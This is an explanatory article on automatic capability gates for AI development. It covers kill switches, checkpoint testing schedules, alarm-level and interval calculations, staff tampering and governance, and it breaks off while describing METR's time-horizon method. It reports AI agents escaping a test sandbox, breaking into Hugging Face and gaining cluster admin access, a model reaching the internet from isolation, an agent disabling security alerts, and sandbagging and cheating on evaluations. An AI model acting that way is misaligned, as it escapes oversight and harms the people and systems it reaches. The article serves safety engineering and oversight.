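# Automatic capability gates in AI development: how they work and how they can be enforced

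## What an automatic capability gate is

An automatic capability gate is a check on an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or on the work people are doing with one, whose result determines whether that work may continue. AI companies have an interest in gates because some abilities of their newest models, such as breaking into computer systems, could cause serious harm during training and testing as well as after release. Since September 2023, they have published policies on when they would halt work. Systems that can carry out a halt are newer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced one called Control Room in November 2026.

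When a researcher wants to run an experiment on that system, such as having a model work through programming tasks, the experiment's code first requests an identifier from Control Room. Each time the experiment needs output from the model, the code sends the identifier to an inference engine, the software and chips that run the model. (Inference means running a model to produce output, whether for training, for a test or for a user.) The engine checks the identifier with Control Room before it produces anything. It refuses if a researcher or a monitoring system has ended the job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The experiment's own code may keep running after a refusal, but it can't get any more output from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

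The refusal is only the end of the process. A complete gate has five parts:

1. a measurement of the model or of the job;
2. a limit to compare the measurement with;
3. a decision rule for what happens when the measurement reaches the limit, and for what happens when nobody can tell;
4. a means of stopping the work;
5. someone with authority to override the result.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure with most of these parts. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators. The limit is a likely violation of a critical security boundary. When an alert reaches that level, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An unresolved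 alert should therefore stop the work, but people still have to stop it, so the response is only partly automatic, although the measurement is automatic.

Gates differ in who can override them. For a long-running model that its staff used internally in July 2026, OpenAI let the monitor pause a session and let the user resume it if they judged the alarm false. This keeps the delay from a mistaken pause short, but it leaves the decision to the person whose work has stopped.

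### Where a gate can sit

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, until the model is good at predicting very large amounts of text. A gate at this stage can count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It can also test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. The test has to run the copy because, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour from inspection alone. With an ordinary program, an engineer can often work out what it does by reading it.

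A reinforcement learning (RL) run usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Some tasks give the model tools, such as a place to execute code, so it can do damage while still in training. A gate can also use more signals at this stage. One is the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes a request, which a small classifier called an activation probe can check for patterns of concern. Another is the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends) across training steps, and using them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

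A model can cause harm even while it is being tested to find out what it can do. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that take many actions in a row through tools) escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report. Test software can include its own stop commands. *Control Channel*, a manual page from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists commands to pause a running test, to cancel it, or to "drain" it, which starts no new test items and lets those under way finish. Draining is sensible when the aim is to save data, but it would be the wrong command for an agent in the middle of an attack because it would let the agent continue.

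Next, the developer's own staff use the model, sometimes with wide access to internal systems. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after a monitored rollout revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, and then wrote new evaluations. A gate at this stage catches problems that one at the evaluation stage cannot, because real work is longer and less predictable than a test.

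Companies make commitments about development as well as release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight, though some companies have changed their policies since. In OpenAI's policy, the severity of the risk determines when safeguards are required. A model that reaches the "High" level needs security controls during development and further safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards against the associated risks during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

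### What a gate measures, and how often

A gate may measure capability, behaviour or compute, and the name "capability gate" is a little loose in covering all of them.

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to bring it out. Testers call this effort elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools or further training. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison included an intention to do it. Without elicitation, a low score is hard to interpret because the cause could be a weak model, a weak test or sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse in a test than it can or would under real conditions.

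Behaviour is what the model is doing now, so a behaviour gate fires only after the model has started doing what the gate checks for. A model that can break into a network may go months without trying, and the gate would not fire in that time.

Compute is a stand-in for capability, since more compute has generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate it before training starts, without relying on a test on which the model could underperform. But compute doesn't measure skill in hacking or biology specifically, and better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute.

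None of these can replace the others. A training run can stay under a compute limit, and its checkpoints can score below every capability threshold, while the agent being trained probes a network it isn't authorized to access.

"Real time" can also mean different things. OpenAI runs its classifiers at every sampled token, which is the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step. On its frontier RL runs, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, and the company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. A checkpoint test can happen only as often as the developer saves a copy of the model and tests it, so any ability gained between tests goes unmeasured until the next one. A claim that a gate works in real time therefore means little without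 the interval between checks. The total delay also includes the time a person or system takes to decide what to do and the time it takes to stop the work.

### Monitors, gates and their errors

The remaining steps can take hours. In September 2026, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet from an environment that should have isolated it. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Diario TI reports. The run continued, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The article also reports OpenAI's admission that the run had failed to stop automatically and that staff were then unsure whether to halt it at all.

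Unlike a monitor, which only warns, a gate can stop the work. OpenAI had a working measurement and a person reading it, but no reliable way to turn an alert into a stop and no shared understanding of the decision rule. OpenAI's *Control Room* is meant to solve the stopping problem, and the company says the longest delay is 35 seconds, counted from when a person or a monitoring system decides to intervene. Because that count leaves out the time between the model's misbehavior and the decision, a 35-second stop would have helped very little in September if the staff had still spent two hours unsure whether to use it.

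Any detector makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a flag when nothing is wrong, and a missed detection is a real problem that goes unflagged. Making a given detector more sensitive reduces missed detections but produces more false alarms. An OpenAI job advertisement for an agent safety researcher lists "missed harmful actions" and "unnecessary blocks" among the things to measure and reduce, along with the burden of approvals. NDTV Profit reports that the company sets its activation probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms.

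That choice causes problems at high volume. A probe that misfires once in a million tokens would raise a thousand false alarms over a billion tokens. This is manageable for a monitor if later layers sort the alarms, but a gate that halted the work every time would be impractical, and the staff would probably learn to override it without looking. Checkpoint tests, by contrast, yield few readings, so the developer must use statistics to decide how much to trust each one.

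### Whom a gate has to hold against

The model itself may defeat the gate by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on evaluations) or by getting around its restrictions, as the agents did in July. It may also disable a safeguard because it misunderstands an instruction. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Cases like this are a reason to put the stop somewhere that neither the model nor the job's code controls. Refusing requests at the inference engine does that because, as NDTV notes, it does not rely on the research workload to carry out a shutdown instruction. Still, the agents in the July incident later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so a developer has to test whether the stop is out of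 the model's reach.

The developer's own staff and management are harder to guard against because they write the limit, run the tests and control the override. An engineer with a deadline can dismiss an alarm, and executives can rewrite the policy. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. Updates are reasonable because knowledge of the risks is changing fast, but the same provision lets a company move a limit that it is about to hit. All twelve also include some intention to set up internal or external oversight. The usefulness of that oversight depends on whether the overseer can see the test results and has the power to stop anything.

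Outsiders, such as rival firms or states, can defeat a gate by stealing the weights and running them on machines without the gate. Eleven of the twelve policies cover the security of weights. Rivals can also train their own models without a gate, and a check inside one company cannot prevent that. If several developers agreed to install gates, each would want evidence that the others were using them, but the technical means of providing it are incomplete. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit. A matching digital fingerprint therefore identifies a checkpoint but does not show that the developer followed the recorded procedure to produce it.

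### Release gates in ordinary software

Software teams used gates long before AI companies did. Automated tests run on each change to a program, and a failed test blocks the change. Teams then limit the damage from bugs the tests missed. In a canary release, they send the new version to a small share of users first. In a blue-green deployment, they keep the old and new versions side by side so they can switch back. A feature flag lets them turn off one function without a new release.

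Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested such gates on simulated robots whose skills arrive as software modules. Over six rounds of upgrades, installing every new module directly gave 72.9% task success, but the rate of unsafe activations rose to 60% by the last round. With staged checks before activation, task success was 67.4% and there were no unsafe activations. When a module's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback to the earlier version succeeded in 79.8% of cases. In this setting, preventing unsafe activations was worth the small loss in task success, but rollback failed too often to be relied on. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes a similar pattern for AI development, with numerical thresholds at each stage that determine whether a model moves forward or back. The proposal includes a plan for testing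 the design but has no results yet.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. The analogy with a quality check is limited because a quality check blocks software that performs too badly, while a capability threshold takes effect when a model performs too well. A team with a launch date therefore has a reason to prefer a low score, which a careless test produces. The response also differs, because a developer whose model crosses the threshold must have safeguards in place rather than fix a defect and retest. Under most of these policies, the work may go on once the safeguards are in place.

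Companies often write capability thresholds as descriptions, which don't give a clear pass or fail the way a software test does. The Anthropic policy that METR examined sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and no program can evaluate "significantly". Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility, while the AI companies xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. After the July break-in, safety experts suggested that OpenAI might have passed its Critical limit for hacking. But a model reaches that limit only if it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and an expert told Fortune (2026) it was unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face attack met that description.

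To automate such a check, a developer has to replace the description with a test and a score that triggers action. A prudent developer sets this score, called an alarm level, below the capability threshold so that action starts before the model reaches it. People still have to judge which test and score to use, and if they choose badly, the gate can fail even when it runs exactly as designed.

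## Testing a model at training checkpoints and deciding whether to continue

After choosing a test and an alarm level, a developer must decide when to run the test. Running a full evaluation after every training step would cost too much, but testing only just before release would be too late, because staff may have worked with a dangerous model for weeks by then. Safety frameworks therefore set triggers for testing, usually growth in compute, the passage of time or the end of a development stage.

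### What sets off a test

Compute triggers mostly use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of using three times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient, which is a ninefold increase in effective compute. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, requires a full evaluation of any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated.

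A developer that applied fourfold spacing within a single 100-day run on constant hardware would test on about day 6, day 25 and day 100, so three-quarters of the training would take place between the last two tests.

Time triggers catch improvements that don't show up in the compute count, such as better prompts, new tools and further fine-tuning (extra training on narrower examples). An earlier version of Anthropic's policy used calendar months as a stand-in for these gains because the company had no metric for them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives a related reason for relying on automated evaluations that can be run often: the company can now improve models "sometimes without major new training runs".

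Testing on fixed dates has its own weakness, because the amount of progress between tests can change. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute triples in six months. Anthropic also calculates in its footnote that if the rate of progress doubled, growth would be 81-fold a year, or ninefold in six months. A six-month schedule that is adequate at the slower pace would allow three times as much growth between tests at the faster one.

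Stage triggers are the easiest to administer, since everyone knows when pre-training ends or a release is due. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups the company's protections by stage, into research, internal deployment and external deployment. But a model may change a great deal or very little during a stage, so some companies combine triggers. Microsoft runs a quick assessment during pre-training, after it and before deployment, and at least every six months. The South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

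### Schedules in the current frameworks

METR's December 2025 comparison quotes the rules on when to test models from most large developers and from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A later section covers the Code's legal force. Anthropic's current rules are in its July 2026 policy, and OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is still the latest published version.

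| Framework | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Stage or event trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Fourfold effective compute since the last full assessment | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation | Discretion of the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None stated | A Risk Report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model; 30 days after finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks |
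| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | None stated | None stated | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold; a checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | None stated | None stated | First external release; later versions with meaningful new capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Points that the developer defines | Points that the developer defines; an updated report every six months for its most capable models | Full assessment before a model goes on the market, and whenever the case for its safety weakens materially |

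Anthropic's older rules come closest to an automatic gate because they included a checkpoint test for one situation. If a model needed the company's ASL-3 security standard (the third of its AI Safety Levels) and the protections were not ready, Anthropic would monitor the next model's capabilities during pre-training. It would pause that training if the new model became as capable as the earlier one.

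Anthropic's current rules concern Risk Reports, which cover released models and models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The reports don't cover a half-trained checkpoint that nobody is using. Anthropic may well test more often than it promises, but outsiders can hold it only to what it commits to. The company says the wording is looser because it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold.

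OpenAI selects a checkpoint for evaluation if it expects that the model could pose a severe risk during development. A model that developed such a risk unexpectedly would have no scheduled checkpoint, even though detecting unexpected risks is a large part of the reason for testing during training. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind says it "may" run automated benchmarks after a pre-training or post-training run ends, which leaves the choice to the company.

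The EU Code is more explicit about testing throughout development. It calls for signatories to run light evaluations at trigger points that they define by time, training compute, development stage or several other measures, and to deepen the assessment if the results warrant it. Signatories must act before proceeding if a risk is unacceptable or if they can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. Developers need to know how fast their model is improving to foresee this, and they also use that knowledge to set an alarm level.

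### Deriving the alarm level

Suppose that the capability threshold corresponds to a score of T on some test, and that the model scores s today. The model's true ability may be higher than s because the test has a limited number of tasks and luck affects the result. Call the allowance for this measurement error e. The testers also need an allowance for weak elicitation, u. Meanwhile the model will keep improving until the next test, by an expected amount g. The developer can continue to the next test only if

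s + e + u + g < T

which is the same as

s < T − g − e − u.

The right-hand side is the alarm level.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and the score rises 6 points each time effective compute doubles. If the developer tests each time effective compute quadruples, there are two doublings between tests, so g is 12 points. With 5 points for measurement error and 8 for elicitation, the alarm level is 50 − 12 − 5 − 8 = 25%, which is half the threshold score.

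Testing more often allows a higher alarm level, which would rise to 31% with a test at every doubling. If tests are scheduled by time, the alarm level depends on the pace of progress. At ninefold growth a year, a model can gain about 9.5 points in the six months between tests, so the alarm should be set at 27.5%. If the pace doubles, the gain is about 19 points and the alarm should drop to 18%. A developer that kept the alarm at 27.5% could let a model cross the threshold between tests.

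Growth is the hardest of these terms to estimate. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a safety buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even if effective compute grew sixfold. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, the company acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer (policy's online history, Anthropic 2026). It said its techniques could not predict this confidently, so it had used observation and rough estimates. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

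In its template, METR asks developers to fit scaling laws, curves relating test performance to training compute. The curve matters because scores on a fixed test often rise slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top. A developer that measured growth while its model was scoring 5% could easily underestimate growth between 25% and 50%. A growth rate from pre-training may also be a poor guide to an RL run, in which a modest amount of compute can greatly improve one skill.

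Measurement error is easier to handle because the developer can reduce it by adding tasks. At scores near 25%, about 300 independent tasks give a margin of error of 5 points either way. With 100 tasks, the margin is 8 or 9 points, and the alarm level falls below 22%.

The elicitation allowance lies between the two. A developer can estimate it by testing an earlier model twice, once with the routine set-up and once with the best prompts, tools and fine-tuning its staff can manage, and taking the difference between the scores. Simple omissions can cause this gap. Anthropic's review found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, in which the tester draws several answers and keeps the best. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. An allowance of eight points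 would be far too small for a model that underperformed on purpose, a problem the next section covers.

The formula adds up the allowances as if everything went wrong at once. This is more sensible than taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as statisticians often do with independent errors, because weak elicitation nearly always lowers the score. The square-root method works for random errors, which are as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Here it would give 9.4 points instead of 13 and an alarm level near 29%, so plain addition will produce more false alarms.

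Published frameworks contain few numerical alarm levels. The AI company Magic commits to building a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations before much further development if a model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at the end of a training run. The Emirati company G42 uses a relative limit. It presumes that its model is below a capability threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have already found to be definitely below that threshold. METR's template has blanks for two numbers that developers should publish for each danger: an "early warning threshold", below which they are confident that the model lacks the capability, and an indicator of the score they would expect from a model that has it.

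### From a score to a decision

Ordinary software tests either pass or fail, which doesn't suit a model that may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes adding a third result, inconclusive, for tests of AI agents. The tester runs the agent many times, computes a confidence interval for its success rate and compares the interval with the required rate. If there are too few runs to decide, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more evidence.

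AgentAssay checks whether an agent has become worse after a change, so a capability gate has to reverse the comparison. With that change, the gate works as follows each time a trigger occurs:

1. Save a checkpoint and hold training at that point.
2. Run the test suite with the agreed prompts, tools and number of attempts. If the suite crashes or results are missing, go to human review with training still on hold. This makes the gate fail-closed: work stops when the checking system itself fails.
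3. Compute a 95% interval for the success rate.
4. Return "continue" if the whole interval lies below the limit, "block" if the whole interval lies above it, and "human review" if the limit falls inside it.
5. Record the inputs and the result before anyone acts on them.

The limit in step 4 should not be the 25% from the last calculation. An interval already accounts for measurement error, so subtracting another 5 points would count the same error twice. The right limit for comparison with an interval is 50 − 12 − 8 = 30%. On a suite of 300 tasks, the gate would return these results:

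| Successes | Score | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 16–25% | Continue |
| 84 | 28% | 23–33% | Human review |
| 120 | 40% | 35–46% | Block |

These are Wilson intervals, which Bhardwaj uses because they behave well in small samples. For a success rate p in n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval has

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n).

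After a block, the developer will want to know whether the model has reached the capability threshold or only come close. Suppose the follow-up evaluation uses 100 new tasks and the model succeeds on 42. The formula gives a centre of 42.3% and a half-width of 9.5 points. The interval therefore runs from about 33% to 52%, and the developer can't rule out a success rate of 50%. With 168 successes on 400 tasks, the score is still 42%, but the interval narrows to about 37–47%, and the developer can rule out 50% under those test conditions.

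The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. If the testers still think that better elicitation could add 8 points, the upper end rises to 55%, and they can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. More tasks can't fix this. The testers have to improve the elicitation until they can justify adding fewer points. The tasks also have to differ from one another, because running the same 100 tasks four times gives 400 results but much less information than 400 separate tasks would.

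Small test suites can mislead even careful people. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. With 36 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so it is weak evidence of which of two similar checkpoints is better.

"Human review" also needs a default outcome, because otherwise training can continue while the review remains unresolved. Under METR's template, a developer that cannot produce reasonably strong evidence that its model lacks a dangerous capability must add the matching safeguards or halt until it has done so. The template also gives the developer four weeks from the start of an evaluation to confirm that its security is good enough for the model, and the developer must halt if it has not done so by then. Even during those weeks, it needs a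 third party to approve a safety case before it scales up a leading model. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next round of training will not take the model past a hazardous threshold without safeguards, and training can go no further than the approved case allows.

OpenAI handles doubt similarly. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Its pre-deployment tests compare proxies for dangerous capability with performance levels fixed in advance, and it recognises that some of these tests can rule a capability out but cannot prove that a model has it. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. That is reasonable when tests are poor proxies for real harm, but it means that people can conclude that a model is below the threshold even after the software raises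 an alarm.

Some conditions cannot be written as a test. Anthropic commits to delaying development, where necessary, if one of its models crosses its threshold for automated AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay lasts until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A checkpoint's score cannot show how far behind a competitor is, so a person has to decide whether the condition is met.

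A gate may also have to check more than capability. Catapang's design uses a "triple gate": a metric gate applies the numerical limits for each stage, a governance gate covers legal and procedural requirements, and an "eco" gate applies carbon and water budgets, which have little to do with dangerous capabilities. For a checkpoint test, the metric gate would run the steps above, and the governance gate could check that the required safety case and approvals exist.

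Both designs are for general AI pipelines, and neither author has tested theirs on a model approaching a dangerous threshold. Catapang has no results yet, but Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer-support and programming tasks. Comparing the pattern of an agent's steps detected 86% of the changes in behaviour, while counting passes and failures detected none. This suggests that a checkpoint test should examine how the model approaches a task as well as whether it succeeds, because a model may start trying new methods before those methods succeed. However, detecting a change in how an agent handles customer-support tickets is very different from detecting a new ability to break into networks, and the result comes from the tool's own author.

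### Many checks in one run

A gate that rarely gives a false alarm on one check may give several over a whole training run. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the model stays safe throughout. The chance of getting through 20 independent checks without a false alarm is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. Checks that reuse the same tasks are not fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still far above 5%.

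The simplest remedy is to limit the chance of a false alarm across the whole run. A developer that wants this chance to be at most 5% over 20 checks can allow 0.25% per check, which gives 4.9% in total. With the same number of tasks, however, this stricter standard leads to more missed detections, which are usually the worse mistake for a capability gate.

Sequential testing reduces the amount of testing needed to meet both standards. The tester checks the evidence after each task and stops when it is strong enough, rather than fixing the number of tasks in advance. If the tester recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every task and stopped at the first convenient result, the real error rate would be well above 5%. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed and Bhardwaj adapts for agents, avoids this by using stopping rules that account for the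 repeated checks.

To apply it to the 30% limit, the tester could compare a success rate of 25%, which is acceptable, with one of 35%, which is not. The software tracks how many times more likely the results so far are at 35% than at 25%. This ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 1.4 (35 divided by 25), and each failure multiplies it by about 0.87 (65 divided by 75). If the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a missed detection, the test ends with an alarm when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18, or clears the checkpoint when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, about 0.105. Nine successes in a row would raise the alarm, and 16 failures in a row would clear the checkpoint.

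The same rule can account for the error budget for the run. With a false-alarm rate of 0.25% per check, the upper boundary rises from 18 to 360, and it takes 18 straight successes to raise the alarm. Reducing false alarms therefore requires more tasks only when the results look worrying, and a model that fails nearly every task still clears the test quickly.

Another approach is to make false alarms less disruptive. The first alarm pauses the run for a second test on fresh tasks, and only a second alarm leads to a long halt. If each test has an independent 5% false-alarm rate, both will give a false alarm 0.25% of the time, which matches the stricter standard. However, the second test can also miss a real problem, so the developer has to make it larger and better than the first. The developer also has to write the rule down before the run starts.

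### Cost and delay

Repeated trials are expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point change takes about 100 trials per scenario at common error rates, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 agent runs. At $5–15 for a complex run on a leading model, one check costs $25,000–75,000, and twenty would cost $0.5–1.5 million.

In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing reduced the number of trials by 78%, which would bring the cost of one check down to roughly $5,500–16,500. It is unclear how much of this saving would carry over to a capability gate. The whole experiment cost $227, or about three cents a trial, so its tasks were much smaller than the ones behind the $5–15 estimate. Sequential tests also save less the closer a model is to the limit, which is when the developer most needs the answer. The paper's largest claimed saving, of 100%, comes from reanalysing recordings of earlier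 runs. That works for some checks on an existing agent, but old recordings can't show what a new checkpoint has learned.

A developer also cannot use the training score as a substitute for separate tests. Verma reports a run in which the reward, the score that training is designed to raise, climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A test on tasks outside the training set would have caught this.

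For a large developer, time is probably a bigger problem than the price of the runs. Some of the most informative evaluations involve people, and these are too slow to repeat at every checkpoint. One example in METR's template compares how well non-experts do, with and without the model's help, on safe laboratory tasks that stand in for weapons work. A practical schedule therefore has two levels, with quick automated tests at each trigger and slower studies when the quick tests reach the alarm level. Anthropic's version 2.2, Microsoft's framework and the EU Code all have some form of this.

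The developer also has to decide whether to pause the run during a test. Pausing leaves expensive chips idle unless other work can use them. If training continues, the model improves during the test, so the alarm level has to be lower to allow for the extra growth. If effective compute reaches five times its earlier level instead of four times before the developer can act, expected growth in the worked example rises from 12 points to about 14, and the alarm level falls from 25% to 23%. For the same reason, an evaluation team that takes a month to reach a decision needs a lower alarm level than one that takes a day.

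Time pressure also affects the quality of tests. Anthropic disclosed in its review of its first year that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The company said the extra days had allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A well-elicited test every six months may be more useful than a careless one every three. But a longer interval also allows more growth between tests, so the alarm level should be lower. In the worked example, at ninefold growth a year, moving from three months to six would lower the alarm level by nearly 5 points.

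### Tampering by staff

All of this assumes that the people who run the gate want it to work. Someone who wants the run to continue can get past the gate without touching the software. They can choose tests on which the model scores low for reasons unrelated to the capability being measured, put little effort into elicitation, or classify a new model as a minor update that needs no test. They can also raise the limit after seeing the result, or rerun the test until the model scores below the limit.

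Rerunning works because test results are noisy. If each test has a 10% chance of missing that a model is over the limit, the chance of at least one pass in five independent attempts is 41%. Selective reporting works the same way. If a model's true success rate is 42%, and staff run five tests of 100 tasks each but report only the lowest result, they will report about 36% on average.

An outsider who sees only that a company replaced a test and then continued training cannot tell whether the company improved the test or evaded it. In the first year of its policy, for example, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy had named for testing autonomy, although one reading of the policy required a formal amendment first. Anthropic believed that the new tasks were stronger, and they may have been.

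The best protection is for the developer to fix the rules in writing before the run begins, including the suite, the number of tasks, the elicitation methods, how it will compute the interval, the limit, and the number of retests it will allow. Catapang does the same for the triple-gate framework, setting success criteria before any trial so that nobody can tune the thresholds to fit the results.

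The argument against fixed rules is that staff may find, partway through a run, that a test is broken or that the threshold describes the wrong danger. A one-way rule addresses most of this by letting staff tighten a limit immediately but applying a looser limit only to later runs. If a test is faulty, the developer can report results from both the old and new versions.

Current policies allow more room than that. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company published five versions between February and July 2026. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, to track the danger better, according to Anthropic. The company logs its changes publicly, so anyone can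 see that a limit moved and when, but not whether someone had already seen a test result. METR's template has a committee approve each change at least two weeks before it takes effect. This prevents a company from changing a limit on the day of a bad result, but not from changing it earlier because it expects one.

Records make such moves easier to detect. Catapang's design produces audit artefacts, which are documents an auditor can check later, and a developer could turn each one into a signed gate record. The record would contain digital fingerprints of the checkpoint and the test suite, the elicitation settings, every result, the interval, the limit and the date the developer fixed it, the verdict, and the name of anyone who overrode the verdict. The signature shows who issued the record and reveals any later alteration. If each record also includes a fingerprint of the previous one,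 nobody can remove a record from the middle of the series without detection.

The system has to create a record when a test starts as well as when it finishes. Otherwise staff can abandon a test that is going badly and leave no trace of it. A signature on a record proves who ran the test, but even a complete set of signed records can't show that the tests were well designed.

Separation of duties addresses the motive to tamper. The team that trains the model hands over the checkpoint, a second team chooses and runs the tests, and someone outside both teams must approve before training can resume. Tampering then requires several people to cooperate, including some who gain nothing from an early launch. In METR's template, a committee and a third-party organisation both review the evaluation and decide which capabilities the developer can rule out.

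The large developers leave the final decision to their executives. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development. The officer also proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it, so the same person helps set the limit and judge whether the company has met it.

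Anthropic has added some checks on that power. The board and the trust must approve any Risk Report that justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports, and staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Those employees may be the most useful check, since some of them will know if a test ran six times and the report mentions only one run. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right, so they could catch a skipped test but would have no reason to object to a weak one.

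## METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

A developer can follow all of these procedures and still get a result it can't use. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. It estimated that the model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. All three estimates came from the same set of runs.

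### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and defined it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

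METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in 4 hours and the other in 9, the task counts as a 6-hour task, since 6 is the square root of 4 × 9. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

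The model then attempts each task six times, using tools. METR fits a logistic regression, a standard curve for yes-or-no outcomes, that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The curve can be written as

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k

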